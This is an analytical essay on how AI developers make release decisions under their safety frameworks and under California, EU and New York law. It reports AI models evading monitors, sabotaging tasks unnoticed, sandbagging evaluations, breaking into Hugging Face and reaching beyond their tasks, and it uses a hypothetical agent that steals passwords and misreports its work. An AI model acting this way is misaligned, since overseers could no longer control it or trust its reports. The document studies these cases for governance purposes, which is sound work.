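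If a research lead and a safety lead disagree about a model, Glaese could settle the matter before the chief executive or the Safety Advisory Group hears of it. Even if she settles it well, nobody above her would know that anyone had objected. Chen's argument is a good reason for safety staff to work alongside researchers from the start, but a weak reason for both to have the same manager when safety staff need to refuse a release. Heron's developer could put alignment specialists on the training team and still require a final signature from someone who answers to the board.

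OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after this change, and its interim safety chief since July publicly explained the decision. That counts somewhat in the company's favour. We can't tell from one withheld release whether the new reporting line helped the researchers make their case or they succeeded despite it.

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks, has had more changes in leadership and structure. In July 2024 the company moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had given up the role by April 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, and it kept that post in the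 July reorganisation.

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, and a company can have good reasons to move people. But changes this frequent tend to weaken a head of safety's objections, because someone new to the job has had little time to earn the chief executive's trust and may not know what the company promised her predecessor.

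### David Robinson's account

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, including GPT-6 Astra's. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic that accused the company of sprinting from launch to launch without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

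He mainly criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted frontier developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. In passages that thezvi quotes, he adds that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

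Under iterative deployment, an executive can answer almost any objection by saying that the company will learn more by releasing the model, and sometimes this is correct. An OpenAI employee known as roon defended the practice against criticism, calling it a "massive success" and arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by releasing models.

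Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but should not release models with known flaws just to release them sooner.

By that standard, the GPT-4o update is a borderline case. OpenAI knew that some of its own experts were uneasy, and it could have spent another week finding out why, but it didn't know that the model was sycophantic. Heron would be a much clearer case because its developer already has the transcripts.

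Robinson's charge is mainly about pace and missing expertise, not a particular release that an executive forced through, so it doesn't confirm what Murati and Toner said. It may describe a more common problem, though, since people who are always preparing the next launch have little time to press an objection to the current one. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible.

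People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and many of Robinson's colleagues have stayed. But Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described him as sober and thoughtful, and called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct". *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, in Mint, reports that OpenAI said it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. GPT-6.1 Astra supports this last claim, but a company can hold back its worst model and still rush the others.

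### What records would settle it

Outsiders mostly hear about releases that went badly and about decisions to withhold a model that the company chose to announce. Suppose two developers each build ten models and withhold one. At the first, safety staff objected to one model and the executives agreed. At the second, safety staff objected to six and the executives overruled them on five. The two companies look equally careful to outsiders unless someone counts the objections.

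A developer could keep a short record for every planned release. It would show the launch date planned before the tests, along with who objected, when, and on what evidence. It would also show who made the decision, why, and what changed in the model or its safeguards before customers got it. Staff should make an entry even when somebody decides that a model needs no review, because otherwise a case like the one Murati described would be missing from the record. The record would also provide information that a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete was hard to get. The employee said safety procedures were so siloed that he or she "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether the company had done it.

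To judge OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update, it helps to know how often testers had said that earlier versions felt slightly off. If they said it about every update, OpenAI had some excuse for discounting the warning, but if they had never said it before, the mistake was much worse.

A document dated before the GPT-6.1 Astra tests could show whether the bar already existed. If OpenAI uses the same tests on the next model it builds from the same base, the results would show whether further training fixed the two faults.

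Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested a delay, which could be especially informative about the committee's influence. If managers had already decided to wait, the requests changed nothing. If they were ready to launch and then waited, the committee has more influence than its formal powers suggest.

An outside assessor could read OpenAI's files and report how many objections there were, how many led to a delay or a change, and how many the leadership overruled. OpenAI would not have to publish the evidence behind each objection. The assessor should also count the objections that staff withdrew and ask those staff privately why they did so. A safety team that expects to be overruled may stop objecting, and without those answers the record would make it look as if the team agreed.

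## What happens when alignment requirements are written as aims?

How far a safety team can press an objection depends a good deal on what the company wrote down beforehand. If Heron's developer allowed one violation in 500 tasks, the alignment owner only has to show that the six violations exceed that limit. If it wrote only that its agents should "stay within their task as far as practicable", she has to persuade others that six is too many, because the product team can fully support that requirement and still ship the agent.

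Published requirements are seldom so openly written as aims. Most read like conditions and become aims only when a release depends on them, because somebody finds that a word is undefined or that the company hasn't yet written the standard it has to meet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an example of each.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed the marks set for all three cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule High out and applied the classification as a precaution.

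Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity brings several requirements, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a model rated High without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

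OpenAI had nearly conceded the facts. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only by reviewing that use afterwards. It wrote in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require.

OpenAI argued that it was not required to produce such a report. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

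#### Two ways to read the table

The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, in the column to the left of the disputed duty, where OpenAI describes the risks of High cyber capability. One risk is that a model that also has long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's controls and compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI interprets the misalignment safeguards in the next column as a response to that risk, which would mean that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

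Critics read the safeguards column literally. In it, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment, but it includes no condition about autonomy. Critics argue that OpenAI could have written that condition into the list too.

A second clause helps OpenAI somewhat. The framework lists long-range autonomy among its research categories, which are abilities that OpenAI does not yet understand well enough to give full thresholds. The response listed beside it requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model "has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Because of where it is listed, this requirement is presumably meant for models that have autonomy, although read alone it would cover GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI was treating as High.

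The appendix supports the critics' reading. A model's lack of autonomy is the first of the five arguments that staff may make in a misalignment report, and the framework suggests supporting it with evaluations showing that the model can't act alone in the way the threat requires. If a model without autonomy never needed a report, OpenAI would have had little reason to list this argument. The critics' reading required OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading required it only to think so.

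OpenAI could not show it. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on stand-ins such as Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that the new model scored 77.3 per cent on that test, up from 64 per cent for its predecessor. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether that score means the model is capable of long-range autonomy.

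The same system card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That does not prove autonomy as OpenAI defines it, which can include deceiving people along the way, but it is awkward to publish alongside the conclusion that the model lacks this autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results of the stand-in tests.

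#### Doubts resolved in opposite directions

thezvi praises OpenAI for treating the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that out, and then applies the same rule to autonomy. If OpenAI can't rule that out either, it should assume the model has it.

A company can't generally assume that every unmeasured ability is present, because it would then need safeguards against everything. But OpenAI had particular reason to be cautious about autonomy, since it was promoting this model for long-running tasks and had said ten months earlier that autonomy needed better tests. It didn't have safeguards ready for autonomy, and it was less cautious there than with the ability for which it did, though that may be a coincidence.

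The next dispute could be over "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase in the requirement that the framework doesn't define. OpenAI said its team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve training and support the deployment of later versions. That doesn't sound like small-scale use, and OpenAI defended itself on autonomy rather than scale. But in a future case it could argue that a few hundred engineers are not "large-scale", and the framework's wording wouldn't rule that out.

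Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. He wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher gives a longer account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which the Midas Project itself published. She points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

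The text supports the critics' reading, but it doesn't establish bad faith. OpenAI voluntarily admitted that its monitoring was inadequate, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case without that admission. thezvi, who believes OpenAI did violate its framework, concedes that critics are in effect punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. OpenAI could have written the same note whether it had always intended the narrower rule or only thought of it in February. Minutes from a Safety Advisory Group meeting before the tests might show which is true.

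The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly operated by themselves for days, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

Those models were newer and stronger, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But it illustrates the danger of waiting for proof of autonomy before building the safeguards, because the proof may be an incident. OpenAI had said in February that future versions of the framework would state its intended meaning more explicitly, but no new version had appeared by early December, so the disputed line was still in place.

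### GPT-6 Astra and the order to halt

The same table is stricter about a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical under the old framework, and began releasing it two days later. At first sight, the company appears to have launched a model that its own rules required it to stop developing.

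OpenAI doesn't mention the halt in *Path to Astra*. It relies instead on the framework's general rule that safeguards for a Critical model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release. OpenAI says Astra could cause such harm if criminals used it for attacks or if the model itself took unauthorised actions, and concludes that its safeguards against both are sufficient.

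The two positions are compatible if the halt had already ended. The clause stops development only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. It includes no waiting period or outside check, and OpenAI does not have to publish the standard. OpenAI could classify a model as Critical and release it the same day, as long as it had specified the safeguards by then. So the two-day gap proves very little, and any breach would have had to happen in the weeks before.

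#### What stopped in August

OpenAI described those weeks as they happened, first in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and then in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent |
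| 18 August | Might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment; many Astra workloads and its largest planned run were still on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Critical | Announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release |

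In February, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the High safeguards. If the same principle applied in August, the halt should have begun on the 7th. OpenAI stopped a lot of work that day, but let work that met the stricter controls continue.

Whether that complied with the clause depends on what those controls were. If they amounted to the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified it and could continue development. If the standard came later, some development continued when the clause called for a halt. By 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined stronger security requirements and started to implement them, which suggests that the standard took shape while some of the work continued. But none of these posts identifies a particular document or date as the specification, so they don't establish a breach.

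A complete halt would also have hindered safety work, because staff need to run a model to test its alignment. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved Astra's workloads into the more secure environments. The clause would have been easier to follow literally if it had listed the kinds of work that could continue.

#### When is a model Critical?

People had argued about the Critical threshold before outsiders heard of Astra's results. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

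In July, several specialists told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have already reached the threshold. Johnston thought so on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the meaning of "all severity levels" could be disputed. The attack might not have involved the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

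OpenAI said in August that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High rather than Critical. According to Fortune (2026), the other was a more capable model that OpenAI never named and has since deactivated. Deactivating it was sensible, but outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI developed a Critical model before Astra without applying the clause.

OpenAI gave much more detail about Astra. The model had broken out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it had combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system. These examples give outsiders a much better idea of what OpenAI means by Critical. A similar list for the deactivated model would help.

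#### How much is "sufficiently"?

Astra's release depended on a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what that means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch called the High standard "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk sounds like the right demand for a model at any level of danger. The framework gives worked examples of safeguards only up to High, so they offer even less guidance for Critical.

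What OpenAI published instead was evidence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.
- In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time. Astra never did.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

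These are real improvements, but Sol is a low bar, since it had just helped break into another company. Half as many serious flags could still be too many, and OpenAI did not say what refusal rate or number of flags would have led it to hold Astra back. The choice of test also matters a lot, since the UK institute later found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol did.

OpenAI found that Astra was worse than Sol in one respect, in that it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. The framework requires the argument for a model's safeguards to remain sound given any such ability that staff discover.

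OpenAI responds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break the rules. That may be right, but OpenAI had presented monitoring as a second layer of defence in case alignment failed. If monitoring works best while the model is well behaved, it adds less protection than it seems to.

The most promising detail is that OpenAI applied a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before it let staff use the model. This sounds like a binding requirement on alignment, and it comes early enough to protect the company's own systems. But the overview doesn't give the score that would block a model, so outsiders can't tell how strict the requirement is.

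OpenAI looks more uncertain than dishonest here. It delayed work at some expense and limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it also warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that only wanted to get around the clause could have kept saying it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, although announcing that a model is unusually dangerous also advertises how capable it is.

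### Changing the standard before the launch

Part of Calvin's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was that OpenAI hadn't updated its rules before releasing the model. Anthropic did update its rules before releasing Claude Opus 4, narrowing its ASL-3 security standard eight days beforehand.

Changing a rule openly beforehand is better than reinterpreting it afterwards, because people can compare the old and new texts. But a company that may rewrite its policy a week before a launch can always comply with it. That standard concerned theft, but a company could change a limit on misbehaviour in the same way. If Heron's developer raised its limit from one violation in 500 to ten in 500 the week before the launch, Heron would pass with its six violations.

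The timing of a late change to a standard doesn't show whether the change was innocent. Engineers may discover that a standard is unworkable only when they try to meet it, and they try hardest when a model will soon have to meet it. But a company that knew it would miss the standard would make the same change at the same time.

A security assessment of Opus 4 against the old standard could help show whether the change affected the release. If Anthropic would have failed, the change made the release possible, and Anthropic should have recorded it as an exception, whatever its motives.

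### Asking the staff instead

A requirement can also weaken because the test behind it stops working. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case on misalignment only if a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. By the time it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, models did too well on its tests for the results to show whether Opus 4.6 could do that job, so Anthropic surveyed its own staff.

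Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised the improvised way Anthropic reached its decision but credited the company for being open about it. Calvin replied that the criticism applied at least as much to OpenAI's ruling on the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out the same day. thezvi, who reports the exchange, thinks both had a point.

When tests can't settle a question about a model, it is reasonable to ask the people who work with it every day, because they know where it gets stuck. But they also own shares in the company and know how a "yes" would hurt it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

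The pressure can have an effect even if nobody lies. Suppose Heron's developer asks 20 engineers whether the agent could replace a junior colleague, and three say yes. Somebody has to decide whether three is a lot. If a manager then asks those three whether they understood the question, one or two may change their minds. Some of the other 17 might have said yes if they had understood the question, but the manager won't have asked them.

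Time pressure also affected the tests. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by thezvi, noted that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that evaluated it. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

This looks like honest uncertainty. Anthropic admitted the weaknesses in its evidence, and it published about 50 pages on the risk of sabotage by the model alongside the 212-page system card. Those pages contain some of what an affirmative case would have included. But the company was still free to decide, based on its own staff's impressions, that the formal requirement didn't apply.

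### Twenty per cent of what?

Meeting alignment requirements takes computing power, and a company can fall short by never providing it. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

A developer can fail to deliver on a promise like this without clearly breaking it. If Heron's developer promises its safety researchers a fifth of its computing power "over four years", it could give them nothing for the first three and still claim to be on course. It could also calculate the fifth from the computers it owned when it made the promise, which might be a small part of what it owns later. Unless there is a record of what the researchers asked for and what they got, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has broken its promise or is just starting slowly.

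OpenAI's newer monitoring system adds a similar overhead, but its resources are much more secure because OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as Sol. A research team that wants to start one of these runs therefore has to find computing power for the monitor too.

This works for a safeguard that each run needs. It is harder to apply to long-term alignment research, because no particular run depends on that work, and a research leader short of computing power can always postpone it.

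### Releases without a safety report

Outsiders can't check whether a company met any of these requirements if it doesn't publish its evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available before its report was ready.

A later case at Google shows that it can be hard to tell even which model a report covers. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google had committed to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project therefore asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

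A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson said that further safety evaluations had found no reason to hold the model back. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the Deep Think update and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this new model all along.

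The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, since more time to think can also raise a model's score. Google's first answer would be weak in either case, because the commitment, as quoted, depends on how much performance rises, not on which model is underneath, and this score had more than doubled. Its second answer would be enough if the evaluations were good, because the quoted passage commits Google to running evaluations but not to publishing them. But outsiders can't tell whether Google tested carefully in private or did very little testing.

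OpenAI handled the record for Astra better. It published its safety findings on the day of release and has since added dated notes to the system card (OpenAI, 2026). In a note dated 22 September, OpenAI explains that it changed some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers can therefore distinguish what OpenAI claimed at launch from what it added later.

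### Turning the aims into gates

Each of these requirements could have been a hard gate with a few more sentences.

| Requirement | What it would have needed |
|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards for a model with High cyber capability | A number of staff or tasks that counts as "large-scale", and a rule that the company assumes autonomy until tests rule it out |
| Halt at Critical | A written Critical standard before any model comes close; a halt that starts when staff can't rule Critical out; a list of safety work that may continue |
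| ASL-3 security | A rule that a model must meet the standard in force when its final tests began, so that any loosening applies only to the next model |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | A replacement chosen before the old tests saturate, with the questions, the respondents and the result that triggers safeguards all fixed in advance |
| Computing power for Superalignment | An amount for each quarter, a published record of use, and no new large training run while the team is owed any |
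| Safety reports | No customer access before publication, and a set rise in performance that counts as a new model |

Rules this strict would increase the pressure that Karnofsky described. If a finding of autonomy automatically stops a launch, the people who want to launch will argue that the model isn't autonomous. The rule for doubtful cases therefore matters a great deal. If an unmeasured ability counts as present, the product team has a reason to pay for a good test, whereas under OpenAI's reading in February the team was better off without one.

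Companies may also respond by promising less. OpenAI drew criticism over GPT-5.3-Codex partly because it had written a specific requirement. A vaguer framework would have left the Midas Project with no specific requirement to cite. Later that month, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from its policy, which the law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) describes as "public but non-binding". Critics who want firmer commitments should probably be gentler with a company that reports missing one than with a company that never made any.

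None of the cases here proves bad faith. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 comes closer, because the model clearly missed a number xAI had published about a week earlier. When requirements are vaguer, outsiders can still look at how a company settles its doubts over time. A company that is honestly unsure should sometimes decide against its own commercial interest. OpenAI did so when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and when it paused work on Astra, but not when it judged the Codex model's autonomy. If a company settled every doubt over several years in favour of release, it would be hard to believe that its uncertainty was honest.

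Accounting has dealt with a similar problem by not letting companies write their own rules. In the United States, as Gallagher notes, a nonprofit board of specialists writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI developers don't have to wait for a similar system before letting an outsider interpret their existing rules. OpenAI could have sent the disputed line to an outside referee in January and given the referee a week to answer, without disclosing the launch date. The referee might well have agreed with OpenAI that the safeguards weren't needed, but staff and critics would have known what the rule required before the model came out.

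## Does the law make companies keep their own gates?

A referee could have interpreted OpenAI's disputed line but couldn't have forced the company to follow that interpretation. A court can do that only if the promise is legally binding, and a safety framework on a company's website has little legal force by itself. If Heron's developer publishes a limit of one violation in 500 tasks and releases the agent after six, a stranger whose files leak usually can't sue over the broken limit alone, because she has no contract with the developer.

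A state attorney general can use consumer protection law to sue a company for misleading the public, and a published limit is a public statement. But the state has to show that the statement was misleading, which is difficult if the company meant it at the time or only said that it "aims" to do something. Since January 2026, California has also had a more direct way to enforce published limits.

### What California requires

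*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that violates its framework therefore breaks the law, even if it misled nobody and nobody was hurt. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) accurately called the company's safety commitments legally binding, although how much they require depends on what the company wrote.

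The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors and internal governance. One of them is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The Act sets no other minimum content for the release decision. A developer has to describe a review, but the Act doesn't specify who must approve the release, how much risk is acceptable, or what result must prevent release. A framework under which the chief executive reads the test results and then decides would meet this requirement.

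Legislators wrote in the Act's findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. They did not make this a duty, so the state can't fine a developer under the Act for carelessness alone.

California had earlier considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 followed, and it relies mainly on publication requirements rather than a prohibition.

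#### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 is a transparency law, but it also covers models used inside the company. The developer's framework must address the risk that such a model will get around the people and systems overseeing it. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public may never read them.

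The Act covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control. Heron's six passwords fall far short of this standard. The Act could become relevant if the developer's own engineers gave Heron access to the systems that train its successor, but somebody would have to explain how a stolen password might lead to a catastrophe.

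Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Heron's four misleading reports would probably not qualify, because Heron deceived its users rather than its developer.

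#### Who may tell the state?

An attorney general can't easily discover that a company skipped its own review, so detection depends largely on the company's staff. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) warned developers that the Act might require them to revise employment agreements and internal reporting channels.

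Heron's alignment owner would have this protection. A product engineer who saw someone switch off the monitoring might not, because risk isn't part of his job. California's general whistleblower law could still protect him, since it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of state law. SB 53 helps him indirectly by making it a breach of state law for a company to violate its own framework.

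### The advantage of a vague promise

Suppose Heron's developer and the maker of Kite, its less careful competitor, both include an alignment requirement in their frameworks. Heron's developer promises at most one violation in 500 tasks and monitoring of every session. Kite's maker promises to "consider model behaviour as appropriate". Each agent then commits six violations in testing, and both companies release their agents. California could prove its case against Heron's developer with a single page of test results. It would have to prove that nobody at Kite's maker considered the model's behaviour, and a record of a ten-minute meeting might be enough to defeat that claim.

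The careful company therefore takes on more legal risk by being specific. Its lawyers may suggest replacing the number with "an appropriately low rate". The Act limits how vague the company can be, because a developer must address all ten subjects and can't make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but a vague statement is hard to prove false.

A company can also put its precise promises in a document other than its compliance framework. OpenAI has the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators as well as its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies may do this simply because regulators in different places ask for different things. But a court might decide that only the compliance document is the "framework" that the Act requires a company to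 follow. The state could then enforce promises in the other document only by showing that they were misleading public statements.

Another gap is that a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Heron's developer might raise its limit to ten violations on Monday, release the agent on Thursday and publish the new limit three weeks later. California could argue that the old version remained in force until the company published the new one. That would be the more sensible reading, but the Act doesn't settle the point. If changes took effect only on publication, outsiders could at least object before the launch.

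### Europe requires a decision about risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025, chaired by Samwald, Bengio and others) explains how developers can do this. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it get more legal certainty and less paperwork than those that prove their compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

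Under the Code, a developer must set criteria in advance for which systemic risks are acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks meet those criteria. If they don't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. This is much closer to a hard gate than anything in SB 53, because the developer must act if a model fails.

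The developer still chooses the criteria. The Code requires measurable levels of risk with a safety margin, so "appropriately trustworthy" would not be enough. Every signatory must also assess four risks, including loss of control. But developers must define the risk levels by what a model can do, and may leave out how it tends to behave. Heron's developer could therefore comply without setting a limit on stolen passwords.

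#### Who must be responsible

The Code is also more specific than SB 53 about who must be responsible. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires a developer to assign responsibility at five levels: the management body in its supervisory role (or another independent body, such as a council), the management body in its executive role, operational teams and, where a company has them, internal and external assurance providers.

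The Code describes one arrangement that will normally satisfy this duty, in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management can't also be responsible for research or product development. OpenAI could not rely on this arrangement if it gave the job to its vice president of research and safety, and Anthropic would have had the same problem when its responsible scaling officer was also its chief science officer. Both could appoint someone else, or argue that a different structure works equally well. Europe's Code still includes a version of the separate safety owner, although this executive monitors the process and doesn't need to approve each release.

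#### The report and the regulator

Before release, the developer must write a model report that justifies its decision to proceed. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. OpenAI's governance framework repeats much of this.

The Commission's AI Office receives the report by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends a shorter version first. An official may be able to read the reasoning on Thursday morning, but Heron can release the model before she finishes.

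The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers make the model report more useful, because a developer that wrote a weak justification may later have to defend it to someone who can test the model.

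The AI Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Code covers development too, but it is less clear what the Commission could do about a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### New York joins in January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

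Legislators in both states passed a rule that could have made it illegal to release a model that was too dangerous, but in each state the governor's objection kept the rule out of the final law. Supporters of the final versions can reply that nobody knows how to measure "unreasonable risk" before a release, and that a judge would probably be worse at it than the company's own staff. This is a fair objection to a vague ban, but a weaker one to requiring the company to set its own measurable limit, as the European Code does.

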